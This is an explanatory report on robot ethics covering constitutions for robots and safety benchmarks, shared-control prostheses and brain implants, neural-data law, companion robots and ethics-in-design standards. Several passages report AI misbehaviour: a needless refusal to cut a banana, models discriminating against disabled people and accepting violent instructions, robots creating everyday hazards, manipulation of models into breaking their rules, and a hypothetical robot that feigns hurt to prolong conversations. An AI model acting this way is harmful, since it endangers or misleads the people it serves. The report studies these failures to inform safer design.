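| 32 rules generated from science fiction, after two rounds | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
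| 128 rules generated from images, after ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average was 84.3%, compared with 58.6% without a constitution, but most of that difference comes from the mode with reversed values. In normal mode, which is closer to how a hospital would use a robot, the best constitution in the table improved the score by only about four percentage points. Even this comparison is rough, because a model without a constitution was instead asked whether the instruction was undesirable.

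Amendment raised the average for one set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. Before amendment, those rules did worse in normal mode than no rules at all. But ten rounds of amendment reduced the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%, so a hospital should test an amended constitution again before using it.

### Short constitutions, long ones and local ones

The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in normal mode, almost as much as the one with 128 rules. Such a short text can work only because the model has already learned what people consider harmful, so it does little to correct a model that has learned this wrongly.

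Longer constitutions generally did better with reversed values. A specific rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" depends little on what the model treats as good. However, the highest-scoring constitution has almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. It slows the robot's decisions and is too long for a nurse to read before a shift, so it loses much of the advantage of being in English. The science-fiction constitution with 32 rules scored only two points less and would fit on a few pages, so it seems a much better choice for a hospital.

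People would still need to edit a robot's written rules, because automatic methods produce some strange ones, such as "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision". In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as a fragile item, which was plainly a mistake. It also objected to cutting an egg because an egg is a living thing, an objection some people would share.

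Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend any universal constitution, because laws, cultures and workplaces differ. A factory may need robots that freeze whenever a person comes near, but a hospital robot that did this would be useless. The researchers say their own constitutions are for research only, and they want people at each site to review and change the rules. It is right to give this job to each site, although a small care home may have nobody with the time or knowledge to do it.

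### Newer models and harder tests

Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and by late 2025 were good at recognising danger from written descriptions. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested them with ASIMOV-2.0, a new version of the benchmark. It has 319 written scenes, 287 short videos and 164 images, each image paired with a limit on what the robot may do. The researchers discarded items on which their human raters disagreed too much. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but also removes some of the unclear cases in which a robot might most need guidance.

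GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, then the leading models of three companies, identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenes. They were worse at judging whether an action would increase or reduce the danger, where the top score was 74%. They also did worse with videos than with text, and GPT-5 had the largest gap, at 40%.

The images tested whether models could follow rules about the robot's body. For example, a model might be told that its robot cannot lift anything over 20 kilograms, then asked to point to the objects it could safely lift. Models broke such rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. A model that understands the weight limit perfectly can still break it by misjudging an object's weight from the picture.

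Jindal and colleagues used 200 examples to teach a robotics model to list every object, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and only then point. They also penalised it for pointing at forbidden objects. After this extra training, it broke the rules less often than any of the major models they had tested. But small, fast models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem for a robot that has to react quickly.

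Google DeepMind has since moved on to testing models as they direct robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that their model stopped a humanoid when someone came near and let it resume once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this way of stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

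The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the company's tests showed a 43% increase in safely completed tasks when people were nearby. The company also published a benchmark for measuring how well models of this kind resist being manipulated into breaking their rules. Infobae gives the newest model's score as 99.5%, up from 82% for an earlier one. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%, perhaps because the scoring was different. Both pairs of figures come from the company and show a large improvement, but even at 99.5%, about 7 of the benchmark's 1,500 prompts would succeed in manipulating the model.

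### What outside testers found

Robocurve, an outside company that evaluates AI in physical settings, reported worse results, with robots exceeding its threshold for acceptable risk in 27% of trials, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. A rule about protecting babies only helps if the model can recognize a baby in the camera image. When the testers deliberately blurred the images, robots exceeded the risk threshold in 88% of trials.

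Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab a baby doll but put a can on a lit stove and a tool in a toaster. The tests show that a model can refuse an obviously violent request and still miss an everyday hazard. They took place before the release of Gemini Robotics 2.5, so they do not show how well that model would do.

Injury reports also leave out harms that do not send anyone to hospital, such as unfair treatment. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Hundt and colleagues tested language models for these harms in tasks such as deciding how close to approach someone, which facial expression to show and whom to rescue. The models' answers changed with the description of the person. For example, they labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people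 described as "able-bodied". Models also accepted violent or unlawful instructions, including one to take away a person's mobility aid.

The models in that study are now old, but discrimination is especially hard to notice in a robot with written rules. For example, a hospital cart's constitution might require it to give way to whoever has the more urgent need. If the model tends to rate some groups' needs as less urgent, the cart will treat those groups worse while apparently following the rule. Each decision may look reasonable on its own, so the hospital would have to compare many decisions to find the pattern.

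*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety research on AI systems with bodies, points out that a robot's action can immediately change the danger it faces, which a written multiple-choice test cannot reproduce. Simulations can, but their operators reset them after an accident, so they do not show whether a real robot could recover. A model that passes a written test may still be unfit to direct a robot, though one that fails is probably unfit.

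### Readable rules without guaranteed obedience

The main advantage of a written constitution is that it covers many cases. Bendel's vacuum cleaner needed a description of a ladybird's colour, dots and shape to avoid sucking one up. A language model given the rule "avoid harming living things" can apply it to ladybirds, hedgehogs and toddlers without a definition of each. It can also name the rule it applied, and a nurse who disagrees with that rule can rewrite it. But, as with Moor's test of justifications, the reason a model gives may not be what produced its decision.

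The disadvantage is that obedience becomes a matter of probability. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a model misapplies its rules once in 1,000 decisions and that a cart makes 200 decisions a day. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

and over a week it is about 75%. Most of these mistakes might be harmless, but nobody could say in advance which ones would be.

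It is also hard to prove by testing that mistakes are rare. To be 95% confident that a model makes a mistake less than once in 1,000 decisions, engineers would need about 3,000 test decisions in a row without an error. Even a perfect score on the 1,140 labelled questions in the first ASIMOV benchmark would not rule out an error rate as high as about 1 in 380. These calculations assume that the test questions resemble the situations the robot will face on the ward.

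Jindal and colleagues hope that better models will eventually meet industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508, which sets reliability levels for safety functions. The standard's lowest level for a function that operates continuously requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and a model that misjudges more than a third of pictures is very far from meeting it.

A constitution's effect can also change with the model, even if nobody edits the text. On the questions from injury reports, agreement was 87.6% when Gemini 1.5 Pro applied Asimov's laws and 92.0% when GPT-4 Turbo did. A hospital that approves a set of rules therefore approves them only for a particular model, and it should repeat its tests whenever the manufacturer updates the software. A rule in formal logic doesn't have this problem, although the detectors that supply its facts may change.

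Robots should use written rules for choices that nobody can list in advance, and conventional controls for limits that they must never exceed. For example, a language model could decide whether a robot cart should let a visitor on crutches go first, while a simple circuit would cut the motor if the cart pushed too hard against anything. Google DeepMind recommends several layers of protection and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The comparison holds only if the layers fail independently. If the planning model and the model that checks it rely on the same blurred camera, both may miss a child, but a force sensor in the bumper would still work.

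## Robots joined to human bodies and sharing control

A hospital cart controls its own movements, so a rule about stretchers applies to the cart. A powered arm attached to a person's shoulder moves according to both her intentions and its software's calculations, so whoever writes a rule for the arm has to decide whether the rule limits the software, the person or the movement they produce together.

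### Prostheses, exoskeletons and brain implants

A powered prosthesis replaces a missing limb and usually takes its commands from electrodes over the remaining muscles. An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that someone wears around her arms or legs, for example to walk after a spinal injury. Some devices add a limb instead of replacing one. The Third Thumb straps to the side of the hand and moves when its wearer presses down with her toes. In 2024 Dani Clode, Tamar Makin and colleagues reported that 98% of almost 600 visitors to a science exhibition moved objects with it within a minute.

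People who cannot use their muscles can control a machine through a *brain–computer interface* (BCI), which measures brain activity with an implant or a cap of electrodes and translates it into commands. The review *Assistive Technologies for Individuals with a Disability from a Neurological Condition* describes a patient with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who learned to reach and grasp with a robotic arm after 13 weeks of training. Brain signals change slightly from day to day, so such interfaces used to need adjusting after a day or two. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2025) reports that a paralysed man there moved a robotic arm by imagining the movements, and that his interface worked for seven months without adjustment because an AI model adapted to the changes in his brain signals.

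Trials have since expanded. In July 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, showed participants steering powered wheelchairs. According to El Español's *Elon Musk logra un gran hito* (2026), the user moves a cursor over live video from a camera on the chair. If she relaxes her gaze or loses concentration, the cursor returns to the centre and the chair slows to a stop. This is sensible in a corridor but could be dangerous halfway across a road. Neuralink had implanted 26 people by the end of June and did not yet have American approval to sell the device. In China, regulators approved an implant called NEO, for restoring hand movement, in March 2026. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) calls it the world's first invasive BCI to reach clinical use.

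The machine can also work through the person's own arm. Keith Thomas broke his neck in 2020 and lost all movement from the chest down. Implants that bypass the injury now let him feed himself and feel his dog's fur, according to a Guardian report relayed in *Brain implant lets a paralyzed man feed himself and pet his dog* (Toohey, 2026). His arm strength rose by 86% in 35 weeks.

### How two commands become one movement

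In shared control, software combines the person's command with the machine's own. The usual formula, which *SAPS* (2026) credits to Dragan and Srinivasa, is a weighted average:

*u* = (1 − *α*) × *u*ₕᵤₘₐₙ + *α* × *u*ᵣₒᵦₒₜ

Here *u* is the command that reaches the motors. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), *α* = 0 gives the person full control and *α* = 1 gives the machine full control.

Suppose the user commands her arm to move towards someone at 0.5 metres a second. The software detects the person and commands 0. If *α* is 0.4, the arm moves at

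0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3 metres a second

Neither the user nor the software chose that speed, which is above the ISO draft's reduced-speed limit of 0.25 metres a second. If the limit applied to the robot's command, that command would have complied, since it was to stop, but the arm would still have exceeded the limit. Raising *α* to 0.5 would slow this movement to the limit, but a user who commanded 1 metre a second would still exceed it. A speed rule for a shared limb therefore has to apply to *u*, the combined command.

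Averaging the two commands can also be worse than following either one. If the user steers her wheelchair to the left of a post and the software steers equally hard to the right, the average drives it straight into the post. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes this problem and some alternatives. The software can switch control completely from one party to the other, or it can leave the person's command alone until a collision would otherwise be inevitable. However, *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2020) cites user studies in which switching frustrated people and reduced their feeling of control.

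Choosing *α* is usually the hard part, according to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), because the right value depends on the task, the user's skill and intentions, and the robot's uncertainty. *SAPS* compares a complete takeover, a fixed 50/50 blend and a blend that sets *α* by how closely the two commands align in direction. If *α* rises with agreement, the machine helps most when the user is already doing what it would do. That suits a person reaching for a cup, but it would be a bad way to protect a bystander, because the machine would have the least influence when its command conflicted with the user's.

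Users also adapt to shared control. In *Individuals Prioritize the Reach Straightness and Hand Jerk of a Shared Avatar*, pairs of people in virtual reality controlled one arm that followed the average of their movements. They prioritized moving the shared arm straight and smoothly over the quality of their own movements. A prosthesis user might likewise learn that her arm slows near people and push harder to compensate, which would cancel the protection slowing gives them.

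With a BCI, software has to estimate the user's command from noisy signals, so even the human part of the formula depends partly on the machine. This remains true when *α* is set to 0.

### How much the helper did

Signals from a cap are less reliable than those from an implant, so an AI helper has to do more. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, built one that watches a table through a camera, infers what the user wants and helps guide a robotic arm. UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that a man paralysed from the waist down moved four blocks in about six and a half minutes with its help, and could not complete the task without it.

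The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the published study, gives results for a simpler task, in which each trial meant moving a single block to a target:

| Participant | Successes without AI | Successes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed from the waist down | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| No impairment (H1) | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| No impairment (H2) | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
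| No impairment (H4) | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The helper clearly made a large difference, although the paralysed man still failed in more than two-thirds of his trials. The researchers had also tested two other people with paralysed legs for a day but stopped because the software could not decode their signals well enough. It is therefore unclear how many patients could use the system.

With the helper, the user steered the arm, but it picked up or put down a block automatically whenever it came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of a possible goal. Under an early version of this rule, the arm once picked up the wrong block. That mistake did no harm in the laboratory, but it might if the objects were two bottles of pills.

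### Whether a limb should refuse its user

An ethical governor like Arkin's could sit between the combined command and the motors and block dangerous movements. But a user who reaches fast towards a man's face may be about to hit him, catch his glasses or defend herself, and the governor would receive much the same speed and direction in each case.

Someone with two natural arms is free to make all these movements and is held responsible afterwards for any that were wrong. A veto fitted only to artificial arms would place disabled people under a restraint that nobody else faces. This objection is even stronger if the arm has come to feel like part of the user's body. Zhao and Lin note that some implant users stop saying they moved the robotic arm and start saying "I moved my arm".

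One good argument on the other side is that an artificial arm may be stronger than a natural one. This supports a limit on force and speed, which requires no judgement about the user's motives. Another good argument is that the arm's software may misread her, which supports a veto over movements she did not intend. People often imagine things they would never do, so if the arm moves when she imagines a movement, a brief angry fantasy might make the arm hit someone. Requiring a separate signal to confirm fast movements near people would reduce this risk, but it would also delay her if she were trying to rescue someone.

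A system that vetoes unintended movements would also make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software misreads 50 of the 1,000 commands a user gives each day, and that an error detector catches 90% of those but also blocks 2% of the correct ones. The detector would block 64 movements a day, including 19 that she wanted. She might accept that at a crowded party but not in her own kitchen, so she should be able to change the setting. She should be free to take risks that affect only herself, just as a competent patient is free to refuse a pill.

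### Feeling in control

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action the *sense of agency*. They can measure it by asking people about it, or indirectly by testing how far apart in time an action and its effect seem. The interval tends to seem shorter to people who caused the effect.

Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016), in *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, used the indirect measure. Participants learned that moving each of two fingers produced a particular tone. Later their movements also triggered a robot hand, which moved either the same finger or a different one. The expected tone made the movement and the tone seem closer together in time, but only if the robot hand had moved the same finger as the participant. A prosthesis that always delivers the cup, but moves in a way its user did not intend, may therefore leave her feeling that she did not do it.

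In *Knowing the intention behind limb movements of a partner increases embodiment*, two people shared a virtual body, and each controlled one of its arms. They felt more agency over their partner's arm when both had the same goal or when they could see the partner's target. A robotic arm might increase its user's sense of agency in the same way, by marking the object it is about to grasp. But the participants had no control over their partner's arm, so a designer could make users feel responsible for movements they did not control.

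Interviews with BCI users suggest the same. For *What is it like to use a BCI?*, Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020) interviewed nine people aged 24 to 77, two of whom had used implants to move robotic arms. All eight who had managed to operate a BCI felt they were the agents. One, Walter (a pseudonym), said about 5% of his commands came out wrong, "but still, it was me who was active". When that happened, he was cross with himself for not concentrating. Another user, Wolfgang, also blamed himself, but added that the measurement might have been poor or the time too short. A third said he felt responsible for what he had done voluntarily, but less so for a system error.

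Nine volunteers in research studies are too few to represent future customers, but their accounts are a reason not to treat a user's feelings of guilt as evidence that she was at fault. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, by contrast, all seven users of a cap reported only partial or low control, and some credited the computer. How people feel about responsibility may depend largely on how well the device works.

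### Whose act it was

Other people also judge the user, and the best evidence comes from cars. In the first study of *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read six stories about crashes and blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for their mistakes. But in 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when a driver and a car shared control and both made a mistake, people blamed the car less.

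*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame such drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame as a car's bodywork absorbs an impact. Some participants said the vehicle could not be blamed because it was only a machine. They tended to hold both the driver and the manufacturer less responsible, which would leave an injured pedestrian with nobody to seek redress from.

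A prosthesis user is even more exposed than a driver, since she cannot easily stop using the device. There are three main views of her responsibility. The first, which most of Kögel and colleagues' interviewees shared, is that the device is a tool and its user is responsible for whatever it does. This view suits a hammer better than a device that decides when to grasp. The second is that she is responsible only for movements she intended and could have stopped. This is fairer to her, although the only evidence of what she intended may come from the software. The third spreads responsibility over a network, as Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü do for robots generally. It includes the manufacturer but does not specify how large each share is.

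The second view is the best basis for blame, and the network is more useful for deciding who pays. In the example of the arm that moved at 0.3 metres a second, the user is responsible for sending it towards someone, and the manufacturer is responsible for a value of *α* that let it exceed the speed limit. If the user intended no movement and the software misread her, the movement was not her act. If a veto stopped her from pulling a child out of the road, whoever designed or approved the veto is responsible. The arm should record her decoded command, its own command and *α* for every movement, because an investigator needs all three to tell these cases apart.

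### Who may keep the brain data

The record of a user's brain activity could clear her of blame, but police, insurers and employers may want it too.

Chile has gone furthest in protecting such data. In 2021 it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. The first test of the amendment concerned Insight, a headset made by the American company Emotiv. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment, bought one and sued. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino recount in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* that he could not export his own recordings without a paid account, and that Emotiv kept users' data for research even after they closed their accounts. The company replied that he had consented and that the research data were anonymous. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Girardi and ordered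 Emotiv to delete his data.

Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues support special protection. They say Emotiv only replaced names with codes and did not explain how this would stop anyone from re-identifying users. Critics reply that ordinary privacy law could have produced much the same result. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* finds that the ruling dealt with stored recordings but did not settle what should happen to the scores and profiles that software infers from them. In 2024 Chile's health authority decided that Insight was not a medical device, so the usual supervision did not apply. A bill with detailed rules was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026.

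Inferences matter especially for robotic limbs because these limbs work by inferring the user's intentions. A log entry such as "user intended to strike" might be wrong, and it would be more damaging than the raw signal.

Other countries have followed with narrower measures. Colorado became the first American state to protect neural data in 2024, according to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology.

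Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) explains that from January 2027, a new California law will bar employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data. The law covers signals from the peripheral nerves as well as the brain, so it might apply if a warehouse lends its staff exoskeletons that read nerve signals and send them to the warehouse. However, it exempts tools that use AI to ensure safety, and an employer could describe almost any fatigue monitor that way. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation. Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) quotes a researcher who expects employers to use such data first to prevent fatigue and later to make management decisions.

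A good rule for a robotic limb would require that the log stay inside the device, that it be deleted after a few weeks unless there had been an accident, and that the user see it before anyone else. The manufacturer would need fresh consent to use the log for anything except repairs and accident inquiries.

### When someone takes the device away

Consent is also a problem at the end of a trial. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six people with implants that warned them of epileptic seizures. Some felt more in control of their lives, while others felt distress and a loss of control. Zhao and Lin discuss a woman known as Patient R, who lost her seizure-predicting implant against her will and said she had lost "a part of me".

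Participants usually agree before surgery to have the implant removed when the study ends. Zhao and Lin accept that this consent is valid when given, but argue that it should not settle the matter years later, because nobody can know beforehand what it is like to depend on the device. They want researchers to ask again at intervals, and to treat leaving a study and having the implant removed as separate decisions. Their view is right when the implant is safe and still works, though it leaves open who would pay for maintenance. An infected implant may have to be removed whatever the patient prefers.

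### Attachment to companion robots

People can become attached to a robot without any physical connection. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü noted that psychologists had already seen a "peculiar attachment" to machines as simple as AIBO, Sony's robot dog.

One of the strongest trials of a companion robot tested PARO, a furry robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke it. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published results for 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some homes provided PARO for 15 minutes three times a week over ten weeks, some provided the same seal switched off, and the rest continued their usual care. Video recordings showed more pleasure and less agitation among people with the working robot than among those receiving usual care. But the working robot was better than the switched-off seal only at engaging people's attention, and a standard agitation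 questionnaire showed no difference between any of the groups. These results suggest that a care home trying to calm its residents might do nearly as well with a soft toy.

PARO does not talk, and the larger trials of machines that do have tested chatbots. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI reported a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but participants chose how long to talk, so the result does not show whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonelier people use chatbots more. A robot that can also follow its owner around the house might have stronger effects, in either direction.

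The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that robot pets benefit their owners only if the owners deceive themselves about what the pets are. This claim seems too strict for most people, who can enjoy a novel without believing it. It is much more convincing when applied to someone with dementia who thinks a robot seal is alive and worries that it has not eaten.

Under the British principles of robotics, robots should not deceive vulnerable users, but a machine would need more precise instructions. A rule in the style of the SLEEC rules could require the robot to answer that it is a machine when the user asks whether it is alive, unless this answer has distressed the user before, in which case it calls a carer. The exception stops the robot from repeatedly upsetting the user without allowing it to lie. A second rule could forbid the robot to say that it misses the user or to act hurt when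 switched off. Engineers could easily check whether a robot follows this second rule, which would also remove a temptation for companies that earn more from longer conversations to use such behaviour to keep people talking.

Dependence is harder to put into a rule. A simple daily time limit would be cruel to someone who has no other company. It would be better for the robot to encourage her to phone a friend, and for a person to check from time to time whether she sees fewer people than before. California has begun with a law, signed in September 2026, that protects minors who use companion chatbots and requires independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

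Rules on dependence should also cover what happens when a robot's maker closes. In December 2024 Embodied, which made a talking children's robot called Moxie, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its servers. Parents had to explain this to children who regarded Moxie as a friend. Embodied later offered software that let owners run the robots themselves. A regulator could require every maker of a companion robot to have such software ready before the first sale.

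## Ethics in design: finding values and turning them into requirements

The rules suggested for companion robots, such as not acting hurt when someone switches the robot off, came from imagining what could go wrong for a particular person. Ethics in design is the attempt to do this methodically while a company can still change its product.

Robots with cameras show why finding values and turning them into requirements may be worth the effort. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that contract workers who labelled images for training AI had posted on social media private pictures taken by test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, replied that the people in the test homes had agreed in writing to share video with the company, but few of them can have expected strangers to post images from it online.

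### A home robot with a camera

Suppose a company plans a wheeled robot for older people who live alone. It will find lost glasses and call for help after a fall, and it needs a camera for both. In 2021 IEEE published a procedure for such projects as its standard 7000. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission adopted it a year later. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), contains five processes, which in plain words are:

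1. Explore the context in which people will use the product.
2. Find out which values matter to the people it affects, and rank them.
3. Turn those values into requirements.
4. Look for anything that could stop the product from meeting the requirements, and design against it.
5. Manage transparency, so that people can see what the company decided and why.

The standard covers how a company works, not what its product must do. ISO/IEC/IEEE give no specific guidance on designing algorithms that respect values such as fairness or privacy.

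Exploring the context starts with a list of the people the robot would affect. These include the owner, her daughter, who has the app, and the cleaner, the visiting nurse and the grandchildren, who never gave their consent. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, add the company's suppliers, because a supplier can undermine a value the company has promised to protect. For this robot, that would include any firm that labels its images. A company may have to drop a supplier that refuses access to its systems. Both writers belonged to the group that drew up the standard, and Spiekermann was its vice-chair.

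To find the values, the team and representatives of the people affected answer three questions, each from a different moral theory:

| Theory | Question, shortened | A possible answer for the home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | What good and harm would follow if people used it on a large scale? | Help would arrive sooner after falls, but burglars might learn which homes are empty |
| Virtue ethics | What would it do to people's characters in the long run? | The daughter might get used to checking on her mother without asking |
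| Duty-based ethics | Which principles does the team want to preserve in society? | Nobody should film a guest without telling her |

If the local culture has another ethical tradition, the team can add a question based on it. A "Value Lead", who understands both moral philosophy and engineering, guides the discussion, but everyone else remains responsible for ethics too.

Spiekermann and Winkler advise against starting from a ready-made list of values. They describe students in Vienna who analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read such a list and named privacy as the most important issue. Another group, which had no list but visited the shop and talked to customers, concluded that helpfulness mattered most, for example in getting an assistant quickly. Because the groups differed in both respects, it is unclear whether the list or the visit led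 to the different answers. But the visit was clearly useful, since "helpfulness" is not on most lists.

The team then sorts the answers. A *core value* is something people want for its own sake, such as privacy. Its *value qualities* are the specific forms it takes, such as no recording without permission. People rarely mention all of these, so the team adds any it finds in law or philosophy. Managers and representatives of the people affected then rank the core values by seven criteria, which include avoiding unnecessary harm, not using people merely as a means, and whether the company's leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking. Existing laws and guidelines also affect the ranking, and in the fashion shop they might move privacy back above helpfulness. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means the ranking still depends partly on the official lists.

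### From a value to a test

For the home robot, the hardest conflict is in the bathroom, where people want privacy but often fall. Spiekermann and Winkler say that teams should not trade core values against each other, so putting safety first would not entitle the company to film the owner in the shower. The company needs a design that serves both privacy and safety.

An *ethical value requirement* links a value to the engineering. Here, the requirement can specify rooms where the camera must be off, because the robot can know where it is without looking at anyone. If the requirement were instead that the camera be off whenever someone is undressed, the robot would have to use the camera to find out.

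The team next asks how the robot might fail to meet the requirement. The standard's term for such a possibility is a *threat*, and a *control* is a technical requirement that deals with it:

| Threat | Control |
|---|---|
| The robot mistakes the bathroom for the kitchen | A radio tag on the door frame tells it to close the shutter over its lens |
| Faulty software switches the camera on | The closed shutter presses a switch that cuts the camera's power |
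| The daughter turns the camera on from her phone | The app has no command for opening the shutter in a private room |
| The owner falls in the bathroom | A microphone listens for calls for help |

A control can create a new threat. The microphone might record a private conversation, so the robot should recognise the call for help itself and store no other sound. The team also documents any risk that remains, for example that the owner might be unconscious and unable to call. For particularly important values such as health, the team would estimate how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do.

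Some requirements call for staff rather than engineering. A "help" button in the shop's app would be useless without enough assistants to answer it, and someone must be available at night to take the home robot's calls.

The company writes everything into a *Value Register*, a numbered record that connects each value with its requirements, threats and controls. If a manager later wants to leave out the shutter to save money, the register shows which promise the company would break. The company also has to be transparent towards users, and IEEE's *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes measurable levels of transparency. A plain sentence in the manual and a shutter that the owner can see would provide much of it.

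The finished requirement could read:

> For any room the owner has marked as private, the shutter must be closed and the camera must have no power from before the robot crosses the doorway until after it has left.

To verify this, engineers would attach separate instruments to the shutter and the camera's power supply, then send the robot into private rooms in several test homes. They should include difficult cases, such as a restart inside the bathroom or an outdated map. After 300 entries without a failure, they could be 95% confident that the robot fails less than 1% of the time. But a robot that enters private rooms ten times a day might still fail three times a month. Showing that it fails less than once a year would take about 11,000 failure-free entries. It is therefore also worth inspecting the switch, which prevents filming whenever the shutter is closed, whatever the software does.

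The requirement makes the robot less useful, because it cannot look for glasses in the bathroom. The robot can meet the requirement without ethical reasoning, which would make it an implicit ethical agent in Moor's terms. The same interviews could have led to a SLEEC rule for the robot to apply, like the one about the curtains.

### Value sensitive design and care robots

IEEE 7000 draws heavily on *value sensitive design*, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues began to develop in the 1990s. Value sensitive design combines conceptual work on who is affected and what they value, empirical work on how people respond to a technology, and technical work on which features support or damage those values. A team can start with any of the three and return to the others repeatedly. For example, it might first build a robot with a shutter and then observe whether people trust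 it.

Spiekermann and Winkler credit the approach with more than 200 case studies but criticize it for lacking a strict process that companies can follow. This flexibility suits researchers, but a company that must show an inspector how it turned the value of privacy into a design feature, such as a shutter, would probably do better with IEEE 7000.

Aimee van Wynsberghe, the critic of artificial moral agents, published a version for care robots in 2013. She took her criteria from the political scientist Joan Tronto, who argues that good care requires attentiveness to someone's needs, responsibility for meeting them, competence, and attention to how the person responds. Designers describe a practice, such as lifting a patient in a hospital, and ask how a robot would change each of these four elements. Van Wynsberghe compared a robot that lifts the patient by itself with an exoskeleton that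 a nurse wears. Both spare the nurse's back, but a nurse wearing the exoskeleton still holds the patient and can notice if the lift is hurting him.

For the home robot, this method would draw attention to the daughter's evening phone call. If she stops calling because the robot watches for falls, nobody will notice that her mother sounds depressed. This problem might easily not come up in interviews about a camera. However, the method depends on an account of good care, so it is less useful to designers of a warehouse robot.

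### BS 8611 and the six-phase procedure

Engineers already assess the risk that a robot will injure someone, for example by crushing a hand. BS 8611, a guide that the British Standards Institution published in 2016 and revised in 2023, extends this assessment to *ethical harm*, which includes damage to people's psychological well-being, to society and to the environment. The assessor starts by identifying hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy or addiction to the robot, then judges the risk of each, chooses measures to reduce it and decides how to check that the measures work.

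Ethical risk assessment is quicker than IEEE 7000 and familiar to safety engineers, but it is less likely to reveal what people would like the robot to do for them. The severity of a humiliation is also harder to estimate than that of a broken finger. Winfield and colleagues still think that all AI and robotic systems would benefit from an ethical risk assessment. In 2020 Winfield and Katie Winkle demonstrated one on RoboTED, an imaginary robot teddy bear, and changed its design as a result, though no manufacturer had to pay for the changes.

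The philosopher Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow, a member of the IEEE 7000 working group, developed a procedure for AI systems in research projects funded by the European Union. They call it "ethics by design", in the broad sense that includes the whole development process. Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a model with five levels that lead from abstract values to specific instructions. It has six phases:

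| Phase | Example for the home robot |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Ask whether the plan is compatible with privacy, and drop it if not |
| Requirements | Write the rule about private rooms and plan its tests |
| High-level design | Include the shutter and a record of its position |
| Data collection and preparation | Treat the training images as biased until tests show otherwise |
| Detailed design and development | Build the controls and document the code |
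| Testing and evaluation | Check that owners understand what the camera can see |

The main difference from IEEE 7000 is that the values are set in advance: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. The full procedure turns them into 63 tasks, because engineers generally have no training in ethical analysis and will do better with definite tasks than with philosophical discussion. An ethicist should look for unusual problems at the start.

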